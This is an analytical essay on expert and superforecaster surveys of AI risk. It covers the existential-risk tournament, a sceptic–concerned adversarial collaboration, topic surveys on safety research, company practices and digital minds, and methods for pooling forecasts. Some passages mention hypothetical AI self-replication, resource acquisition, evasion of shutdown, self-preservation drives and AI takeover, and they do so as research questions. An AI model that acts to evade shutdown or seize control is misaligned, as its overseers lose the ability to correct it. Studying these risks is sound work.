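The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The figures for AI come from AI experts only.

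| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption.

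### Twenty-two people try to change their minds

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

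The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents aim to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

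The debate explains little of even this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs. Three of them credited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release, and only one cited something like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

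### Few events would close the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would change participants' beliefs about 2100. For the most promising cruxes, each participant estimated the chance of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The institute used these answers and the participant's current estimate of the risk to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen. This calculation used the same weighted average that links the forecasts in the virology capability survey.

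The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

The table gives group medians for six of the events. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
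|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
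| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.)

The METR question was among the most effective at reducing disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If METR made such a finding, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold but remain far below the concerned group's.

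For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would respond if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median sceptic would ignore such a change among alignment researchers. These answers show whom the participants trust but not what evidence would persuade them, because nobody specified why the people they trust would have changed their minds.

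Economic growth and most measures of AI ability made little difference to either group's risk forecasts. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The September 2026 proof of a Millennium Problem may well count if it holds, but neither group's median risk forecast would have differed by more than four percentage points depending on whether AI solved such problems. Similarly, in METR's pilot survey, assuming faster AI research did not make forecasts of extreme societal events converge.

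The 5% figure is for single events. The organisers didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising events happened together, which could change their views far more.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably become powerful this century. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

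The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead people to rate their own lives as very poor. This question covered both a longer period and a wider range of harms. On a separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Including mass death short of collapse therefore does little to close the gap, so the near-agreement must come mainly from the longer period or from counting widespread misery.

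The definition of existential catastrophe also leaves out some of what worries specialists. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy growing would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. The institute replied that its advisers concerned about AI risk had thought the definition covered enough of the risk, and that it had struggled to define the other outcomes precisely.

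### Many steps to disaster, or many steps to safety

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four issues: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether it would still be hard to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. AI safety researchers have relevant expertise on AI systems' goals, but they probably know less than specialists in pandemics or food supplies about whether anyone would survive.

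The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument about power-seeking AI as a series of premises, and both specialist reviewers and superforecasters have assigned probabilities to them. Comparing these probabilities shows which premises they disagree on. Their differences may be smaller than the final numbers suggest, because moderate disagreements about each premise multiply. If an argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before, someone who gives every premise a 70% chance ends up at 12%, while someone who gives every premise 40% ends up at 0.4%, a gap of almost thirtyfold.

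The choice of steps can also affect the estimate. The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant countered that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs six successes and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 53%. The two approaches should give the same result only if people are willing to assign probabilities close to 100% where warranted.

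In a survey at the end of the project, each group summarised the other's arguments well, except that the sceptics left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out this omission.

### Choosing to study a risk

People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on it than people who find them weak. A survey of AI safety researchers would therefore show a great deal of concern whether the arguments were good or bad, so their concern is weak evidence that the arguments are good. Their reasons may still be good, and other people can examine those directly.

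The tournament shows signs of such selection. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the announcement that quotes the full report. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual even among those who signed up.

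Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and biological threats. Either a general tendency to see the world as fragile or a reasoned belief that governments handle emergencies badly would produce this pattern, but knowledge of AI alone would not.

In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Specialists who talk mostly to one another could easily misjudge outside opinion in this way, but that doesn't show they are wrong about AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. That could apply to superforecasters as much as to experts.

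Career choice can't fully explain concern about AI risk, because the machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who had thought little about the subject had the same median risk estimate as the full sample.

The sceptics were a selected group too, because the institute chose them for their low estimates. Readers of its summary disagreed about what the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates shows. One thought that an argument that doesn't persuade careful people after many hours is probably too weak to justify a high estimate. Another objected that the organisers had picked people who already disagreed with the argument. The objection is right about the sceptics' starting estimates, which carry no new information. But the sceptics had plenty of room to raise their estimates and didn't, which is some evidence against the arguments, though 11 people is a very small sample.

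### Have the generalists heard the arguments?

Scott Alexander offered a different explanation on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many participants in the tournament had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was not enough time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that the tournament spread its debates too thinly over 59 questions. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with.

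The 2023 follow-up partly tested whether lack of exposure explained the sceptics' views. They read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century, and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The sceptics' median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Lack of exposure is therefore a poor explanation for the views of these 11 people, though it might explain those of the many superforecasters who never spent 80 hours on the subject.

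It might also explain the views of AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at NeurIPS, with a response rate of about 10%. Many knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety:

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
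| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Markov random fields (a machine learning concept, for comparison) | 41% |

Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

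The data fit the selection argument just as well, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. The relationship is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Around a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are much more worried than the others, so they could produce much of this correlation. Calculating the correlation without them would be a better test.

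People can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so the results didn't depend on who chose to read what. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the texts had no statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that exposure would change minds, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

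### The numbers people see first

Anchoring occurs when people shift their estimates toward a number or scale they have just seen. It matters most when they have no experience to check their estimates against, as with extinction.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, respondents' estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. That is equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. The cause might be the format, since people rarely use percentages below 1%, or the examples of low-probability events printed beside the question. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which was more likely and proposed an experiment to test the two explanations.

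An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still make a thousandfold difference. Some sceptics clearly didn't limit themselves to whole percentages, since the lowest initial estimate in the 2023 project was 0.0000001%.

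Earlier estimates can act as anchors too. The 2023 question about whether superforecasters would change their minds included their 2022 median of 0.4%. Participants needed some such figure to understand the question, but they could also infer from it what answer would seem respectable. Background reading can have the same effect if it includes its author's probability. Organisers can measure this influence by collecting a first estimate before showing any material, and by giving different material to randomly chosen groups.

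### Checks that need no outcome

The reasons people give for their forecasts can guide research even when nobody can score the forecasts. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, so testing AI systems for such behaviour is more likely to persuade them than more theory. Forecasters who disagree widely about probabilities may also disagree less about policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

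Participants in the 2023 project answered the METR question twice, first spending about ten minutes on it and later about an hour on a slightly reworded version. The concerned group's median probability for the event fell from 40% to 25%, while its estimate of the risk if the event didn't happen rose from 12% to almost 23%. Both changes are far larger than the 1.2 points by which the question was expected to narrow the disagreement, so the ranking of cruxes deserves little weight.

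Organisers can also check whether a group's answers are consistent. Someone who gave both of the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction, 0.38% overall and 1% if AGI exists by 2070, could consistently give AGI by 2070 at most a 38% chance. Alexander estimates that the tournament's forecasters gave AGI by 2100 about an 80% chance. More than half of that chance would then fall in the last 30 years of the century, which is an odd view. The medians may come from different people, but an organiser could find out by showing each forecaster their own answers and asking which one they want to change.

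## Surveys that map a field: research priorities, governance and AI consciousness

If the aim of a survey is to find out what informed people think, its answers don't need to be scored. For example, a funder of AI safety research wants to know which lines of work specialists consider promising and how far they agree. A topic-specific survey can cover a smaller field than AI Impacts' surveys do and describe opinion there in more detail.

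*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports researchers' ratings of 105 areas of work on making AI reliable and secure. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports experts' views on whether companies that aim to build AGI should adopt 50 safety practices. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collects forecasts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports how AI researchers in general and the US public answered some similar questions. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human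 language, gave their own views and guessed their colleagues' answers.

| Subject and date of survey | Whom the organisers approached | Invited | Answered | Main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2024–2025 | Authors of key papers in each area, and other specialists | 515 | 53 | Two ratings per area, from 1 to 5 |
| Practices at AI companies, 2023 | Selected experts from companies, universities and non-profits | 92 | 51 | Agreement, from −2 to 2 |
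| Digital minds, 2025 | Researchers reached through research groups, networks and contacts | – | 67 | Probabilities and written reasons |
| Subjective experience in AI, 2024 | Random selection of authors from six leading AI venues | 10,550 | 582 | Probabilities, dates and agreement |
| NLP, 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at the field's main venues | Open call | 327 | Agreement on four levels, and predictions of others' agreement |

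Schuett and colleagues received only 51 responses, but these came from more than half of the 92 people they invited. For each of the most popular practices, 50 of the 51 agreed that companies should adopt it. Even if all 41 people who did not answer had disagreed, 54% of the invited group would still have been in favour. The NLP survey cannot establish majority support in this way, because its 327 respondents were only about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified.

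### Options a generalist could not list

Earlier surveys, including those by AI Impacts, had asked about AI safety research as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 20 categories and 105 areas. They started from published reviews and revised the list with about 15 specialists. A generalist could probably have named a few of the categories, but probably couldn't have named or ranked most of the areas.

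Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them for importance and tractability. Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack.

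The separate ratings for importance and tractability are more useful than the combined score for promise. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its combined score is poor. A foundation with $10 million might reasonably skip such work, while a government with $1 billion might start with it.

The ranking is fragile, because the average area received only about five assessments, and 29 areas had too few to rank. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, had a promise score of 21.25. Four people rated its tractability, but only three rated its importance, all giving it a 5. If the fourth had answered "neutral", its importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to 19.1, moving it from first place to joint fourth. Detecting hidden capabilities came sixth, but 16 people rated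 it, so a funder can trust its score more. Two of the 15 areas on the published shortlist fall below the minimum tractability score of 4 that O'Brien and colleagues say they applied.

Specialists can also add options that the organisers missed. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from their list of 50 practices, respondents suggested another 50. Some were variations on the original list, and only two came from more than one person. Because the suggestions overlapped so little, there are probably many more that nobody mentioned.

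### Three groups on digital minds

The survey on digital minds and the broader one on subjective experience produced similar forecasts. The table gives the median probability that a computer system with subjective experience will exist by each date. The 28% is interpolated between the 20% that Caviola and Saad report for 2030 and the 40% they report for 2040.

| Date | Digital minds survey | AI researchers | US public |
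|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | About 28% | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

Caviola and Saad worried that their respondents were unusually inclined to take digital minds seriously. The broad survey somewhat eases this worry, because Dreksler and colleagues told the AI researchers they invited only that the survey was about AI. If selection had made the specialists' forecasts much too early, we would expect the two groups' forecasts to differ more.

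The similarity also suggests that the specialists' knowledge made little difference to their forecasts. Philosophers who have spent years on consciousness gave forecasts close to those of people recruited from an online survey site. The match is harder to interpret because the definitions weren't identical. Caviola and Saad counted brain simulations, which should raise the probability, but excluded systems with much less capacity for welfare than a human, which should lower it. Dreksler and colleagues regard their own forecasts as more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology.

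The obstacle that the specialists mentioned most often in their written reasons was a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from creating digital minds. Someone who gives a low probability of digital minds by 2100 may therefore be confident that computers can be conscious but expect humanity to lose control of AI first. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems.

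On some questions, the specialists disagreed too widely for the median to represent their views. When asked what share of digital minds people would create intentionally, they gave a median answer of 37%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 85 percentage points. A reader who saw only the median might wrongly conclude that they shared a moderate view.

Most respondents doubted that a computer system without subjective experience could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it, but their written answers barely discussed the published arguments that it could. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether respondents had rejected those arguments or never heard of them, and they propose presenting the arguments in a later survey to find out.

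The broad survey was better suited to comparing groups. 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of AI researchers. Most of the public also thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but most AI researchers did not. As AI therapists and judges become more common, the public may therefore start to regard them as conscious while the people who build them do not.

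### What "I don't know" reveals

About a quarter of Schuett and colleagues' respondents answered "I don't know" when asked whether AI companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a system for managing risk across a whole organisation. The researchers suspect that many didn't know the term, and say they should have explained it better. They had mostly invited people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and suggest that future surveys include experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who might well know more about such frameworks.

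If the organisers had required an answer, those 13 people would have guessed, and readers couldn't have told their guesses from informed opinions. Forecasting surveys usually require a number. Adding an "I don't know" option would lose some answers, but it would show which questions the sample is poorly equipped to answer.

Michael and colleagues offered no neutral option, because they wanted people to take a side, but respondents could say that a question was ill-posed or that they weren't informed enough to answer. On three-quarters of the questions, fewer than 10% of respondents used these options or declined to say. The published percentages exclude those people, so "51% agree" means 51% of those who took a side.

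### What researchers think their colleagues think

Michael and colleagues could check the NLP survey's meta-predictions as soon as the survey closed, because they were about opinions respondents held at the time rather than about a future vote, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
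| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers hold several false beliefs about their field's views. But guessing could also explain some of the gaps between predicted and actual agreement. Respondents predicted agreement by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. If respondents chose bands at random, the average prediction would be 50% for every statement. Popular views would then look underestimated and unpopular ones overestimated, even if nobody held a false belief. Guessing may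 partly explain the result on scaling, where the average prediction was near 50% and individual predictions varied widely.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. Only 11% of respondents chose the correct band for the statement about other disciplines, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. On explainable models, the average prediction was further from 50% than the true figure was, which random guessing would not produce. In these cases, many researchers seem to have held mistaken beliefs about their colleagues rather than guessed. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error.

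Such mistakes can affect what people work on. A young researcher who wants to use ideas from cognitive science may drop the project because they believe reviewers won't value it. Michael and colleagues suggest another reason such work is rare despite its popularity: few people know how to get useful results from it. If so, better methods would help more than correcting the false belief.

People can also mispredict a survey's results because they misjudge who will take part. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict their own expert group's median answer on the chance of digital minds by 2040. The AI research and policy experts predicted 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. They may have underestimated how seriously their profession takes the idea, or they may have overlooked that colleagues who find it absurd would be less likely to join a survey about it, in which case the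 error would be little evidence of what the profession thinks.

One version of this problem can be tested for NLP researchers. Academics were overrepresented and favored work drawing on other disciplines more than people in industry did. But 68% of industry respondents also wanted more of this work, well above the predicted 53%, so the surplus of academics can't explain the whole prediction error.

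### Invitations through the authors' networks

Small fields rarely have a membership list, so organisers often start with people they know and ask them for more names. People who know one another tend to read the same papers and share assumptions, so the results may reflect the views of a circle of acquaintances rather than those of the field. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they already knew.

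Caviola and Saad asked respondents how connected they were to the communities around LessWrong and two related forums, where people discuss AI risk and effective altruism. The median rating among the 52 who answered was 7, apparently the top of the scale. Members of these communities may agree because they have examined the same good arguments, or because they keep hearing the same opinions from one another. Caviola and Saad say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

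The NLP survey shows how much difference an uneven sample can make. Michael and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, on mailing lists and through personal contacts, and 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Americans were also more likely to think that a model trained only on text could understand language (61%, compared with 31% of Europeans). Since 51% of all respondents agreed, agreement outside the United States must have been about 37%. Reweighting to the association's membership gives

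0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%

That correction turns an even split into a modest majority against, but the main finding, that the field is divided, still holds. The correction can't adjust for traits that nobody has measured in the wider field, such as how much time people spend on Twitter.

O'Brien and colleagues began their search for respondents with researchers cited in their list of research areas. This brings in people the organisers have never met, though the organisers still choose which papers to cite. Dreksler and colleagues drew names at random from a large list of published AI researchers. This avoids personal networks, but most of the people it reaches have probably thought little about consciousness.

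Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence when they recruit from the same networks. O'Brien and colleagues see their respondents' high ratings for dangerous-capability tests as confirming what Schuett and colleagues found two years earlier. In the meantime, AI companies, non-profits and government institutes had adopted such tests, so the later respondents knew more about how the tests worked in practice. But both surveys recruited from a small community and may have questioned some of the same people. If so, the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

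### Rating one's own field

O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew well. This makes the ratings better informed, but it also means that many respondents were judging the value of their own work and might benefit from more funding for the areas they rated highly. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own areas.

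They see a strong signal in 52 of 53 respondents rating at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. This is weak evidence of good opportunities, because few people would spend their careers in a field where they thought every line of work was unimportant or intractable.

Inflated ratings could distort the ranking if researchers in some fields exaggerated more than others, since different people rated different areas. The most believable ratings are those that go against the rater's interest. Theoretical work, such as the study of why training methods succeed, ranked near the bottom even though its raters had chosen it as a subject they knew. The low tractability rating for security work is harder to interpret, since someone who thinks $10 million would achieve little may be hoping for $100 million.

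O'Brien and colleagues could test for this bias in another round by asking respondents which areas they work in and having them also rate a neighbouring area. If cybersecurity researchers rated their own area much higher than people in adjacent fields did, their written reasons might show whether they know something the others don't or are promoting their own work.

Respondents' interests also complicate the survey of company practices. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the 50 practices most, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues found these differences statistically significant, but their test appears to treat ratings as independent even though each person could give up to 50. That would make the differences look more certain than they are.

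Company staff were less supportive of some practices that would give outsiders power or stop work. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 among academics. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among everyone else. None of these differences was significant, and company staff favoured scrutiny by rival companies more than others did, so self-interest is at best a partial explanation.

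### Agreeing on a principle

On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was high partly because the statements were abstract. Almost everyone supported third-party audits of models, for instance, but the survey did not specify what access auditors would get or what would happen if a model failed.

Such agreement settles little about later decisions. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside evaluators tested it for several risky abilities, including persuasion. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its risk framework. Someone who agreed in 2023 that companies should evaluate dangerous capabilities could approve of that change or object to it without contradicting their answer.

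Wide agreement also doesn't show that a practice works. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so they can't tell whether respondents had evidence that audits prevent harm or just thought audits were sensible. Agreement among fifty people is much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same few papers than if each has seen an audit succeed or fail.

The NLP survey suggests that a field's consensus is not a reliable forecast. In mid-2022, 83% of those who took a side rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. They may still prove right, since the claim covers the rest of the century, but anyone who relied on their scepticism would probably have been surprised by how fast language models improved over the next few years. The survey also included a prediction that can be tested more firmly in 2030, when 61% expected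 at least one of the year's five most-cited systems to clearly draw on the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues noted that the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to.

Forecasts about digital minds may never be tested in this way. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, AI researchers and the public both gave a median probability of only 60% that people could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

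## Combining specialist and generalist forecasts

A survey of opinion in a field can report disagreements without resolving them, but an official deciding whether to require a safeguard usually needs a single estimate. If specialists and generalists have both answered the question, the official can use one group's forecast or combine the two. Combining them is usually safer, but how much it helps depends on whether the groups make different mistakes, and hardly anyone has measured that for AI.

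### Pooling 8.6% and 2.3%

In the 2022 tournament, experts assigned a probability of 8.6% to the actual outcome of the Olympiad question, and superforecasters assigned 2.3%. The simplest way to pool these forecasts is the arithmetic mean, (8.6% + 2.3%) / 2, or about 5.5%.

The median of two forecasts equals their mean, but the median of many does not depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, compares the median and the mean on a set of ForecastBench questions. For the general public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112, so the median seems to help most when some of the answers are careless.

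An overall median can also fail to reflect the smaller group's forecasts. If 89 superforecasters all said 2.3% and 80 experts all said 8.6%, the overall median would be 2.3%. An organiser who wants both groups to count can pool each group's forecasts separately and then combine the two results.

The third rule works with odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The geometric mean of n odds is

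pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The experts' 8.6% corresponds to odds of 0.0941, and the superforecasters' 2.3% corresponds to odds of 0.0235. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0471, or a probability of 4.5%.

Extremising pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.0471 to 0.0102, and the probability falls from about 4.5% to 1%. Alur and colleagues use a power of √3, or about 1.73, which would give a probability of 0.5%.

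| Forecast | Probability | Brier score, given that AI won gold |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Arithmetic mean or median | 5.5% | 0.894 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.5% | 0.912 |
| Superforecasters alone | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| Geometric mean of odds, power 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.980 |

One outcome can't show which rule is best. If AI had not won gold, the order of the scores would be exactly reversed.

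The Brier score of the arithmetic mean is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' Brier scores. For two forecasts, the improvement is the square of half the distance between them. Here that is 0.0315², or only about 0.001, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for forecasts of 20% and 80%. Averaging therefore helps most when forecasters disagree widely, but it doesn't guarantee a better score than the best forecaster's.

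### When to push a forecast further out

Suppose two people start at 50% and each then sees a clue that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If they saw the same clue, the pooled forecast should stay at 70%. If they saw independent clues, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, and the forecast should be 84%. The geometric mean of odds gives 70% in both cases. Squaring the mean odds gives the right answer for independent clues, and partly overlapping clues need a power between 1 and 2.

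*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters who each interpret their own part of the evidence correctly. On any non-trivial problem in that model, moving the combined probability slightly towards 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

However, pushing a combined forecast away from 50% may move it in the wrong direction. In an example from *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), it rains on 20% of days, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters evidently have some reason to expect rain, so the combined forecast should move up from 30%, away from the base rate of 20%, whereas the usual rule would move it down.

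The assumed base rate greatly affects the combined forecast for the Olympiad question. If both groups started from a base rate of 1% and then found independent evidence, the experts' evidence multiplied the odds by 9.3 and the superforecasters' by 2.3, which together imply a probability of 18%. If both groups had started from 50%, the same two forecasts would imply 0.2%. Nobody knows the base rate for something that has never happened before, so on questions like this, even whether the combined forecast should be higher or lower than the two groups' forecasts is a guess.

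The two groups' evidence wasn't independent, since both had read much of the same public news about AI. Both also expected slower progress than occurred. Extremising a combined forecast increases its error when forecasters agree because they share a mistake.

On ordinary questions, extremising has a good record. Alur and colleagues found that it improved their system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.109, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The superforecasters' medians were also too close to 50%, since the power that worked best for them was 1.72. These questions were mostly about politics, markets and similar subjects, where different people know different things. Metaculus's extremised forecast had mixed results on AI questions. It also gave more weight to users with good records, so any gain may not come from extremising.

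### Why adding more specialists stops helping

Suppose n forecasters' errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term, which is noise that differs from person to person, but not the first, which is the error they share. With r = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6σ² for five forecasters, 0.529σ² for 17 and 0.505σ² for 100, and it cannot fall below 0.5σ² for a group of any size.

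So a survey of 17 specialists, the number of virologists in the laboratory study, can be almost as good as a survey of 100. Small size alone is often a poor reason to dismiss a topic-specific survey. A small sample is still a problem if r is low, since noise then makes up most of the error, or if the 17 are unrepresentative of their field.

Adding a second group of forecasters can reduce the error that specialists share. Averaging the forecasts of 17 specialists and 17 equally accurate generalists gives an error variance of 0.529σ² × (1 + c)/2, where c is the correlation between the errors of the two group averages. This is 0.265σ² if c is 0, 0.397σ² if c is 0.5, and 0.503σ² if c is 0.9. Even when c is 0.9, adding 17 generalists helps about as much as adding 83 more specialists.

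Combining specialist and generalist forecasts can improve accuracy even if one group is less accurate than the other. If the errors in the two groups' average forecasts are independent, a simple average of the two beats the better group's forecast as long as the worse group's error variance is less than three times the better group's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.7 times.

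Combining forecasts does not remove a bias that both groups share. In the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40% of beginners with language models to succeed, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%, so the average of the two forecasts, 28%, was much less accurate than the superforecasters' forecast alone.

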